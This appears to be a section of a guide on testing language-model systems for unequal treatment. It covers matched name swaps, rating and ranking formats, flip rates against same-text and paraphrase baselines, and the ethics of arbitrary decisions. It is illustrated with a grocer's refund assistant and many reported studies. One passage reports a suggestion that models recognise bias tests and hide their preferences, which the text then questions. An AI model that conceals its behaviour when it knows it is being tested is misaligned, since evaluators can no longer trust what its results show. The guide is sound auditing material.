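Suppose two groups have true failure rates of 5% and 8%, and 90% of the people labelled as members of each group actually belong to it. The tester will measure rates of 5.3% and 7.7%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 3, and will need about 1,650 cases per group to detect it instead of 1,055.

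When a group is small, most of the people labelled as members may not belong to it, even if the guessing method is accurate. For example, if 40 of 1,000 customers belong to the group and the method is right 95% of the time for members and non-members alike, it labels 38 of the 40 correctly but also labels 48 non-members as members. Only 44% of the customers labelled as members belong to the group, so the measured gap in failure rates is less than half the real one. The measured gap can also be too large if the guesses are related to the failures. A method based on postcodes, for instance, may find only the members who live in poor areas and have more trouble with the system for reasons unrelated to their group.

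When some people's group is unknown, the tester can calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose two groups each have 900 labelled people, and the model fails for 45 people in the first group and 72 in the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. It also fails for 20 of another 200 people who have no group label. If those 20 all belong to the second group and the other 180 to the first, the gap is 5.8 points. If the 20 belong to the first group and the 180 to the second, the first group's failure rate is 0.4 points higher than the second's. These extremes are unlikely, but asking even a sample of the 200 people for their group would narrow the range.

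### Choosing queries adaptively

If the tester already has a large set of labelled cases but can afford few queries, they can choose each query based on the answers so far. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, do this for systems that give each input a score, such as how toxic a comment is. They measure accuracy by the probability that the system scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The aim is to estimate how much this probability differs between comments about two groups. Their method, BAFA, works as follows:

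1. Query a small starting sample that covers both groups.
2. Train two small language models to imitate the answers so far. Push one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Query the comments on which the two models disagree most, since these answers will do most to rule out one of them.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close together, and report their midpoint.

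Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling over 20 repetitions. The table shows how many queries each method needed before the average error fell below a set limit.

| System | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

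The headline saving, a factor of 41, comes from the first row and is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The researchers also gave that system a large gap, 0.14, by deliberately training it on wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups. The test on biographies is more realistic because it used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, with a natural gap of about 0.02 to 0.045. There the saving was a factor of 5 at the strict limit and 1.4 at the looser one. The looser limit means little here, because a tester who sent no queries and guessed that the gap was zero would also be within 0.05.

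BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the labelling work. Each test drew on about 50,000 texts whose correct answer and group the researchers already knew. BAFA also deliberately selects unusual texts, so a tester can't report the failure rate among them as the system's failure rate.

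## Matched tests that change only the sign of group membership

If the grocer's assistant refuses second-language customers more often, a matched test can show whether the cause is their language or harder complaints.

### From résumés to language models

In the best-known matched test, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, each under a name common among either Black or White Americans. Employers called back the applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points. They also describe a much larger 2022 experiment, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

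Researchers in the hiring field experiments had to compare averages over thousands of applications, because an employer who received one résumé under eight different names would notice. A tester can send a language model every résumé under every name, each in a new conversation. This makes the comparison more precise but often less realistic. The employers in the field experiments were really hiring, while most studies of language models test a general-purpose model with instructions the researchers wrote.

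### Building the test

The tester starts with base cases that contain no sign of group membership. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Besides replacing the names, they changed pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed mentions of a husband or wife and of ethnic background, because these could have contradicted the new identity. Invented cases need less cleaning but may leave out things that affect real decisions.

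Next, the tester chooses names that people associate with each group, usually from a published survey. Each group needs several names, because with only one the tester can't tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that name. The model also has to associate the names with the intended groups. If it doesn't, the test may find no gap for that reason alone. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

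Testers can use dialect or second-language phrasing instead of names to signal group membership, but this changes the wording throughout the message, so it is harder to keep everything else the same. In the grocer's test, someone who knows both ways of writing should confirm that the two versions of a complaint give the same facts and ask for the same thing.

Every base case should then appear with every name. A side test in Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, broke this rule. On a five-point scale, job applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. But the applications given Black names were already weaker by 0.43 points. After the researchers gave every application an equal share of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

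The tester shuffles the runs, as in any comparison between groups, but analyses the results in pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models and asked whether to call each applicant back. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. It called back only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers, gives (953 − 443)² ÷ (953 + 443), or 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Because each job advertisement supplied four pairs, the researchers also checked the result using one average per advertisement.

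Pairing can save many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap *g* when a share *d* of pairs have different outcomes, the tester needs about

pairs = 7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of first-language complaints and 8% of second-language ones. With separate complaints for each group, the tester needs 1,055 per group. If the complaints are matched, and 4% fail in both versions, 4% only in the second-language version and 1% only in the first-language version, then *d* is 5%, *g* is 3%, and about 430 pairs are enough. Matching reduces the number needed because some complaints fail in both versions for reasons unrelated to the customer. If failures are completely random, as with assistant A, matching doesn't reduce it.

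### Early results that disagreed

Studies of models released up to 2024 reached opposite conclusions. In Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to write scenarios for 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from approving a loan to granting parole, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, but was less favourable to people over 60. When only a name signalled race, the effect of race was much smaller, and for Black people it was not significant. Gaebler and colleagues also found that models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. Their draft covers eight models, and the published version covers 11.

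In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) found the reverse. They asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle or what salary to propose. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, collecting 168,000 replies. GPT-4 mostly gave less favourable answers for Black and female names, and the least favourable for Black women's names. Five other models showed a similar pattern.

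The studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. The models in the teaching study read a résumé and an interview, while many prompts in the GPT-4 study gave little more than a name. When Salinas and colleagues added a relevant number, such as the bicycle's list price, most of the gaps disappeared. Other details reduced the gaps less reliably, and a description of a house for sale created a racial gap in the suggested offers.

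Gao, Jiang and Yan propose that the direction of the gap changed as developers altered how they train models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names in their test, while each of the 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was their only model from 2023, and the model's age can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured people who were not white in Anthropic's test, and a version of GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in the teaching study.

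Results also depend on which sign of group membership the tester chooses. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models expressed positive attitudes when asked openly about African Americans, but made strongly negative associations when only a speaker's dialect signalled race. Lukk (2026) reports in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how models distribute financial aid, that training on human feedback seemed to widen this difference in Hofmann's study. Explicit labels do not always produce the kinder result, and sometimes they produce the larger effect, as with Claude 2.0. In a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different signs of the same group changed the replies in only partly overlapping ways, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the sign. A test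 with names is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats dialect.

Realistic detail can also change the result. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions against bias stopped working once prompts included realistic hiring context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

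### Medical cases

Omar and colleagues published a large matched test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

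The review reports that clinical guidelines did not justify the differences. A tester needs a standard like these guidelines when the changed detail could be relevant. Homelessness, for example, may be a good reason not to send a patient home to rest, so a different recommendation is not automatically unfair.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a product that the public uses, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of symptoms and sent each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17.0% of replies about Black patients and 14.3% of replies about white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from about −8 to +14 points, and the researchers say they can't rule out a gap that matters. In one diabetic emergency,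 the product underrated the urgency in 4 of 8 replies for the Black patient and 1 of 8 for the white patient, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 28% of the time.

The same test did detect a larger effect when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommendation then shifted in 13% of replies, compared with 3% otherwise.

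### How the format can create or hide a gap

Lukk argues that much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ask the question. *FairFund-Bench* contains 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and Lukk gave them to 14 models in several formats. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These effects are small, but a researcher who used only ratings would have reported a different direction of bias from one who used only rankings.

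A five-point rating can hide a slight preference because two applicants can both get a 4, while a strict ranking reveals it because one of them has to come first. A yes-or-no question shows only the differences that move someone across the cut-off. Lukk also cites a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which models preferred women when choosing among several candidates, but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing candidates one at a time. Testers should use the same format as the product. The grocer's assistant handles one complaint at a time, so testers would learn little about it by having it rank complaints.

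Rankings also raise the problem of ties. If the applications are identical apart from the name and the instructions forbid ties, the model can only choose by name or by position in the list. If it usually picks the first application and the tester always lists the White name first, the result will look like a racial preference. Allowing ties avoids this, but then the model may rank everyone equally, and the test gives no estimate. When Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 between requests that differed only in the names, the typical model split the money equally every time.

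Lukk therefore also used *disguised* comparisons, in which the requests differ in content as well as name, so that no single list looks like a test of bias. A *transparent* comparison changes only the name. The table shows one way to balance a disguised comparison of four groups, using four profiles of different quality.

| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, profile 1 | Black, profile 2 | Hispanic, profile 3 | Asian, profile 4 |
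| 2 | Black, profile 3 | White, profile 4 | Asian, profile 1 | Hispanic, profile 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, profile 4 | Asian, profile 3 | White, profile 2 | Black, profile 1 |
| 4 | Asian, profile 2 | Hispanic, profile 1 | Black, profile 4 | White, profile 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once with every profile, so neither position nor quality favours a group on average.

In Lukk's disguised lists, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time when race varied, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias. But part of the rise may be noise. The average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random variation can only push it up, and lists with different stories leave more room for random variation. A tester can check this with a *placebo* comparison, which uses the same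 kind of list but divides names from a single group into imaginary groups, so that any gap between them is noise.

### A large test that found no clear gap

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each domain, they combined each of 12 nameless profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision about it. They also ranked profiles within four kinds of list, each containing four profiles, with ties allowed.

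| Kind of list | Profiles | What else differs | Lists in which all four tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | Ethnic group of the name | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical | A hobby or neighbourhood | 100% |
| Disguised | Different quality | Ethnic group of the name | 0% |
| Placebo | Different quality | Names from one group only | 0% |

Lukk suggested that models might split money equally because they recognise a test of bias and hide their preferences. The second row makes this explanation less convincing, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. The models may have had no reason to prefer anyone. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because when asked, the models usually described both kinds of identical list as tests of fairness.

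Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones and women with men, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

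The ratings may still slightly favor Black applicants. The advantage was 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of what Lukk found, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. The lending interval, 0.016 to 0.074, would be convincing on its own but not as one of 36 intervals. The hiring decisions did not show the same advantage. The models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, a difference well within the margin of error.

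To check that a test could have detected a gap, a tester can plant a difference of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. For the grocer, the tester could change 3% of the second-language outcomes from "granted" to "refused" in a copy of the results and confirm that the measured gap grows by 3 points. This checks only the analysis. To check that the assistant reads the complaints, the tester can add a fact to them that should change the answer, such as a purchase date outside the refund period.

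Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in the triage rankings. The test measured those of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly above zero. It measured those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The test could therefore detect a moderate bias, but could not reliably detect one as small as Lukk's.

The strongest evidence for the null result comes from equivalence tests that use Lukk's published effects as the margins. In hiring, the data put any rating advantage for Black applicants below 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. The first ranking data were too imprecise to support a similar conclusion. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they added 600 lists for each model after seeing those data. The larger sample put any ranking penalty below 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067.

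Lukk found that margin for Asian claimants, while the tighter bound is for Black applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking penalty. The bound is useful evidence that any penalty for Black applicants is small, but it doesn't directly rule out the penalty Lukk reported for Asian claimants. The ranking tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 positions or more in lending and 0.23 or more in triage, so they could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

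The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects is uncertain, so the results show only that the order of the list can matter about as much as the names. A tester who always put the same group first could create a gap as large as any this study measured between groups.

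The null result doesn't cover rankings that forbid ties, because the models could always declare one. The study also used only 12 invented profiles per domain and signalled race and gender only through names. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. When they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, so turning it off probably did not hide a larger gap in the ratings, but this check was small.

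Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original aid requests. The estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, +0.193 rating points for Black claimants and −0.064 positions for Asian claimants, but both intervals included zero. Something about the aid requests may cause the reversal, or the reversal may be a small effect that this repeat was too imprecise to confirm. In hiring, names appear to have had at most a small effect on how these five models rated and ranked Black and White applicants.

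### Whether a name swap isolates race

Names can suggest social class, age, religion or foreign birth as well as race. If a model proposes a lower salary for one name than for another, it may be responding to any of these. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures the effect of names, and that most such studies do not directly identify the effect of race.

They reply that the result still matters. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, intentionally treating people differently because of race, from *disparate impact*, a practice that falls more heavily on one group without a sound justification. A model that gives worse answers for names common among Black Americans disadvantages Black people whether it is reacting to race or to class. The name test is therefore evidence of unequal impact, even if it can't show the cause. Some legal scholars go further and argue that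 unequal treatment based on such a name should count as racial discrimination.

This reply is convincing if the question is who gets worse answers, but less helpful to a developer who wants to fix the problem. The developer can vary class separately, for example by giving each name both a well-paid and a badly paid job. If the gap between Black and White names persists when the stated job is the same, missing information about income probably did not cause it. Omar and colleagues varied income in the patient's description, so they could report that it affected the recommended scans.

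A name swap can also miss unequal treatment. A hiring tool that deletes names before reading applications will pass every name test, but it can still mark people down for a college, a neighbourhood or a way of writing that is more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from what was left. Passing a name test shows only that the name made little difference, so the tester also needs to compare error rates between groups, which includes every route by which group membership can affect the result.

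### Gaps in tone and content

Many chatbot conversations don't end in a decision, but the replies can still differ between groups. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they took the first message from real conversations and generated new replies with different names in memory. One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. They compared the names Ashley and Anthony. With one name, the replies were split almost evenly between the two meanings, and with the other, 95% of replies used the same meaning. The difference disappeared when "5" was changed to "some", so a single example is weak evidence.

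A second model compared the replies and judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will do so by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. For example, if 4% of pairs suggest nursing to the woman and medicine to the man, and 3% do the opposite, the net rate is 1%. For gender, rates were below 0.1% in a random sample of English messages. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks. For story requests, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the newer models.

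The study found no significant difference in the quality of the replies. Its results on gender are more reliable than those on race, because the judging model's ratings matched people's ratings closely for gender stereotypes but less well for racial ones. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current products.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in tone. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B the same 30 requests for career advice, repeating each with eight different descriptions of the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the US, but the difference was less than one word per reply.

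The evidence for this difference is weak. Eight identities make 28 pairs, which gives 224 comparisons across four measures and two models. About 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and the researchers made no correction for this, calling the study exploratory. They also ran each prompt only once per identity, so an extra "might" in a reply to a younger man may have come from his identity or from the model's normal variation between runs.

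## Separating unequal treatment from unstable answers

Suppose the grocer's tester writes 1,000 complaints, each in a first-language and a second-language version, and sends every version once. In 60 pairs, the assistant grants a refund for one version and refuses it for the other. The customer's language may explain some of these differences, but others might have appeared even if the tester had sent the same text twice.

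### Sixty pairs that differ

The 60 pairs could split evenly between the two groups or mostly favour one of them.

| | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first-language version gets a refund | 30 | 45 |
| Only the second-language version gets a refund | 30 | 15 |
| Group gap | 0 points | 3 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| McNemar's test | 0 | 15 |
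| Pairs with different decisions | 6% | 6% |

If language has no effect on any complaint's chance of a refund, each differing pair is equally likely to favour either group, however unstable the assistant is. McNemar's test checks this, and its statistic for the uneven split is 15, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions, often called the *flip rate*, is 6% for both splits, so it cannot distinguish them. In the even split, the group gap alone would not reveal that any decisions differed.

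To find out why the pairs differ, the tester needs a *same-text baseline*, which is how often the assistant's decision changes when it gets the same text twice.

| Split | Same text sent twice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30–30 | Differs in about 6% of cases | Ordinary variation between runs |
| 30–30 | Never differs | The version changes 60 decisions, but the effects cancel out |
| 45–15 | Differs in about 6% of cases | Mostly ordinary variation, plus a small shift against second-language customers |
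| 45–15 | Never differs | The version changes all 60 decisions, and 45 go against second-language customers |

In the second row, the assistant might be harsher on second-language customers whose delivery was late and on first-language customers whose food was damaged. These differences cancel out, so the average gap is zero even though the assistant treats the two groups unequally for both complaints.

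### Comparing the flip rate with the baseline

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline for AI agents that make medical decisions. One agent was run ten times on each of 16 invented patients, with nothing changed between runs. Across six yes-or-no decisions, two runs disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. The average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so a tester can't use one model's baseline for another.

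If a complaint has a chance *p* of a refund in one version and *q* in the other, then

chance that the decisions differ = average baseline of the two versions + (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose every complaint has a 70% chance in the first-language version and a 67% chance in the second-language version. The average baseline is 43.1% and the expected flip rate is 43.2%. These differ by only about 0.1 points because the formula squares the 3-point gap. A tester would need about 3,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with McNemar's test, but over four million to detect it by comparing the flip rate with the baseline. A flip rate close to the baseline is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the baseline for both versions and for each kind of decision, and using the paired test to check whether answers flip more often in one direction.

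Their small pilot shows why the baseline is still useful. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. Without the repeat, the 6 changes could have looked like evidence of bias. The researchers had also accidentally reworded one prompt in the reference runs, so they draw no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

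Testing at temperature 0 can exaggerate the effect of group membership. If changing a customer's name lowers the chance of a refund from 51% to 49%, it makes little difference to customers when the product samples its answers. At temperature 0, the same shift can change the answer from always a refund to always a refusal.

Accounting for the baseline can also change which model appears more affected by changes to the input. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre staff. DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.88% and a baseline of 9.00%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower flip rate, 5.41%, but its baseline was only 1.33%, so changing the input had a clearer effect on Claude.

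### Rewording as a second baseline

Even a flip rate well above the same-text baseline may not be due to group membership, because the model may react to almost any change in the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%.

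They also reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which had reported that models change their treatment advice in response to gender and writing style more than clinicians do. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit being tested. In one of their tests, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

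A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline flip rate and can hide a real effect. A demographic edit can also shift answers consistently in one direction while flipping them about as often as a paraphrase does. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, the odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 40%, yet the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase. They found this shift in the model's internal scores. To detect it, a black-box tester would have to count the answers that changed in each direction over many pairs.

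### The same complaint in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used both kinds of baseline to test decisions much like the grocer's. The main test used 1,000 real complaints about financial companies from a public US database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

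Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites and gave a single answer. Jev judged both sets and gave a probability for each outcome. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once on these complaints.

Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles got slightly more generous decisions, while place made no detectable difference. The largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 percentage points, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.83. Adding 2,000 complaints from an earlier exploratory stage raised GPT-4o-mini's status gap to 0.84 points, with an upper limit of 1.11, so a gap slightly above one point remains possible.

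Individual decisions varied more than these averages suggest.

| System | Two styles get different monetary decisions | Complaints whose monetary decision varies across the 36 styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

GPT-4o-mini awarded money to only 8.6% of the rewritten complaints, so a flip rate of 3.8% is larger than it seems. A complaint that wins money in one style has about a 22% chance of losing it in another (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%). Priest warns against dividing flip rates by group gaps to decide which harm is worse, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a gap but not in a flip rate.

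Some of this disagreement may come from unstable answers rather than style. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same texts again, it chose the same one of the three outcomes 97.2% of the time. The other 2.8% includes changes that did not involve money, so variation between runs may explain much of the 3.8%, but probably not all of it.

For Jev, Priest measured how much probability moved between the three outcomes. On average, 2.1% moved when Jev scored the same text twice, and 5.8% when the order of the options was reversed. Between rewrites by the two different models, 9.1% moved when the style was the same and 9.2% when it was different. Changing the style therefore added almost nothing to the effect of a new paraphrase. A statistical model divided the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money for a given complaint as follows:

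| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The individual rewrite, or style effects specific to one rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and variation between repeats | 12% |

Each model wrote only one rewrite per style, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations in the third row, and some of the 39% may be a real effect of style. The 47% comes from the experimental method, since real customers don't have two models rewrite their complaints. It doesn't inflate the rates of differing decisions, because those compare rewrites by the same model.

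### Whether the facts stayed the same

If a rewrite drops a date or makes an accusation less certain, a different decision may be correct. Priest had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compare all 36 versions of each of 40 complaints with the originals, without seeing the decisions. Claude found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions, and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. At least one model flagged 13.2% of versions, but both flagged only 1.8%.

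The two auditor models gave the same verdict on 84.5% of versions. But both usually found no important change, so they would have agreed on about 82% by chance, and kappa was only 0.16. Both detected at least 98% of the deliberate changes to key facts, so they disagreed mainly about subtler changes. The true share of altered complaints is uncertain because nobody checked the verdicts against human judgments.

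Changed facts probably don't explain most of the instability. After Priest removed every version that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts had changed, the rate of differing monetary decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. The estimate for Jev is imprecise, and the true fall could be nearly half.

In 200 of the complaints, Priest either added a documented bank error or made the problem the customer's own fault. The difference between each system's answers to these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as its biggest style gap, so the systems were not simply ignoring the complaints.

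### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If writing style causes the gaps, a company could rewrite every complaint in plain, polite English before deciding on it. Priest tried this on 500 complaints, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite all 36 versions of each. The table shows the gaps on a scale where no action counts as 0, a remedy without money as 1, and money as 2.

| Gap | As written | In one standard style |
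|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, education | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| Jev, age | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, education | +0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o-mini's gaps almost disappeared, but two of Jev's reversed, so younger and less educated styles now did slightly better. The benefit was smaller for monetary awards alone, where GPT-4o-mini's status gap fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points, compared with a fall of 87% on the full scale. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions for GPT-4o-mini, although Jev's reversal appeared again.

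Individual decisions did not become clearly steadier. The average difference between two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and stayed about the same for Jev. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is itself a paraphrase, so it can remove a consistent effect of style while adding new variation in wording. Averaging the results across three standard styles cut score differences by almost a fifth. But for monetary decisions, a majority vote across the three styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement only from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could also be chance.

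The grocer should therefore measure the gap and the instability again after adding such a step. It should also keep the original complaint, because standardising made the texts less emotional and could hide signs that a customer is vulnerable.

These results come from writing styles that models invented, not from the writing of real older or poorer people. The study did not vary race, gender, dialect or whether English was the writer's first language, so it provides little evidence about the grocer's second-language customers. It also had no answer key, so even the most consistent decisions may be wrong.

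### Differences between trained models

Earlier research on arbitrariness compared models trained in the same way on slightly different data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on different samples of COMPAS, a dataset about whether people reoffend. All 100 made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another, whose prediction would depend on which model a court used.

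The paper's measure, *self-consistency*, is how often two models agree, rather than how often two repeated runs agree. With a more complex type of model on the same data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction when too few agreed. In almost all their tests, error rates became equal or nearly equal between groups without any fairness method. The gap between groups had often varied widely from one individual model to another, so a gap in a single trained model may be due to chance in its training sample.

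This doesn't excuse a gap in a deployed system. If a bank uses a model with an accidental gap of 5 points, that gap affects its customers for as long as the model is in use, even if another training run would have produced none. The combined models also gave no prediction in the hardest cases. On Old Adult, a standard income dataset, the error rate among the people left without a prediction was close to 40%, and someone would still have to decide those cases.

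A black-box tester usually can't retrain a product but can compare it with competing ones. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups in the larger study was significant after correction. But the share of replies that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A patient's treatment could therefore depend heavily on which model the hospital chose. The first part of that study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions between groups, so it does not show that the models treat everyone equally.

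### Whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer that screens applicants with a poor rule mainly harms its own interests, and applicants have no right to make it pursue those interests efficiently. Exceptions include cases where the employer discriminates by race or breaks a promise to use announced criteria.

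They argue that the moral problem arises when many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, because the same people may then be rejected everywhere. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. They propose making decisions less uniform, for example by choosing at random among several equally accurate models for each applicant.

Priest cites this argument to support the view that arbitrariness at scale matters morally in its own right. But for Creel and Hellman, the harm is repeated exclusion, which random variation can reduce. On their account, assistant B, which always refuses the same customers, may be worse than assistant A, which might grant the refund on a second attempt.

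The argument fits jobs and loans better than refunds. The grocer owes a refund to any customer who qualifies under its written policy, so a random refusal wrongs that customer even if it happens only once. Creel and Hellman's exception for announced criteria seems to allow for this.

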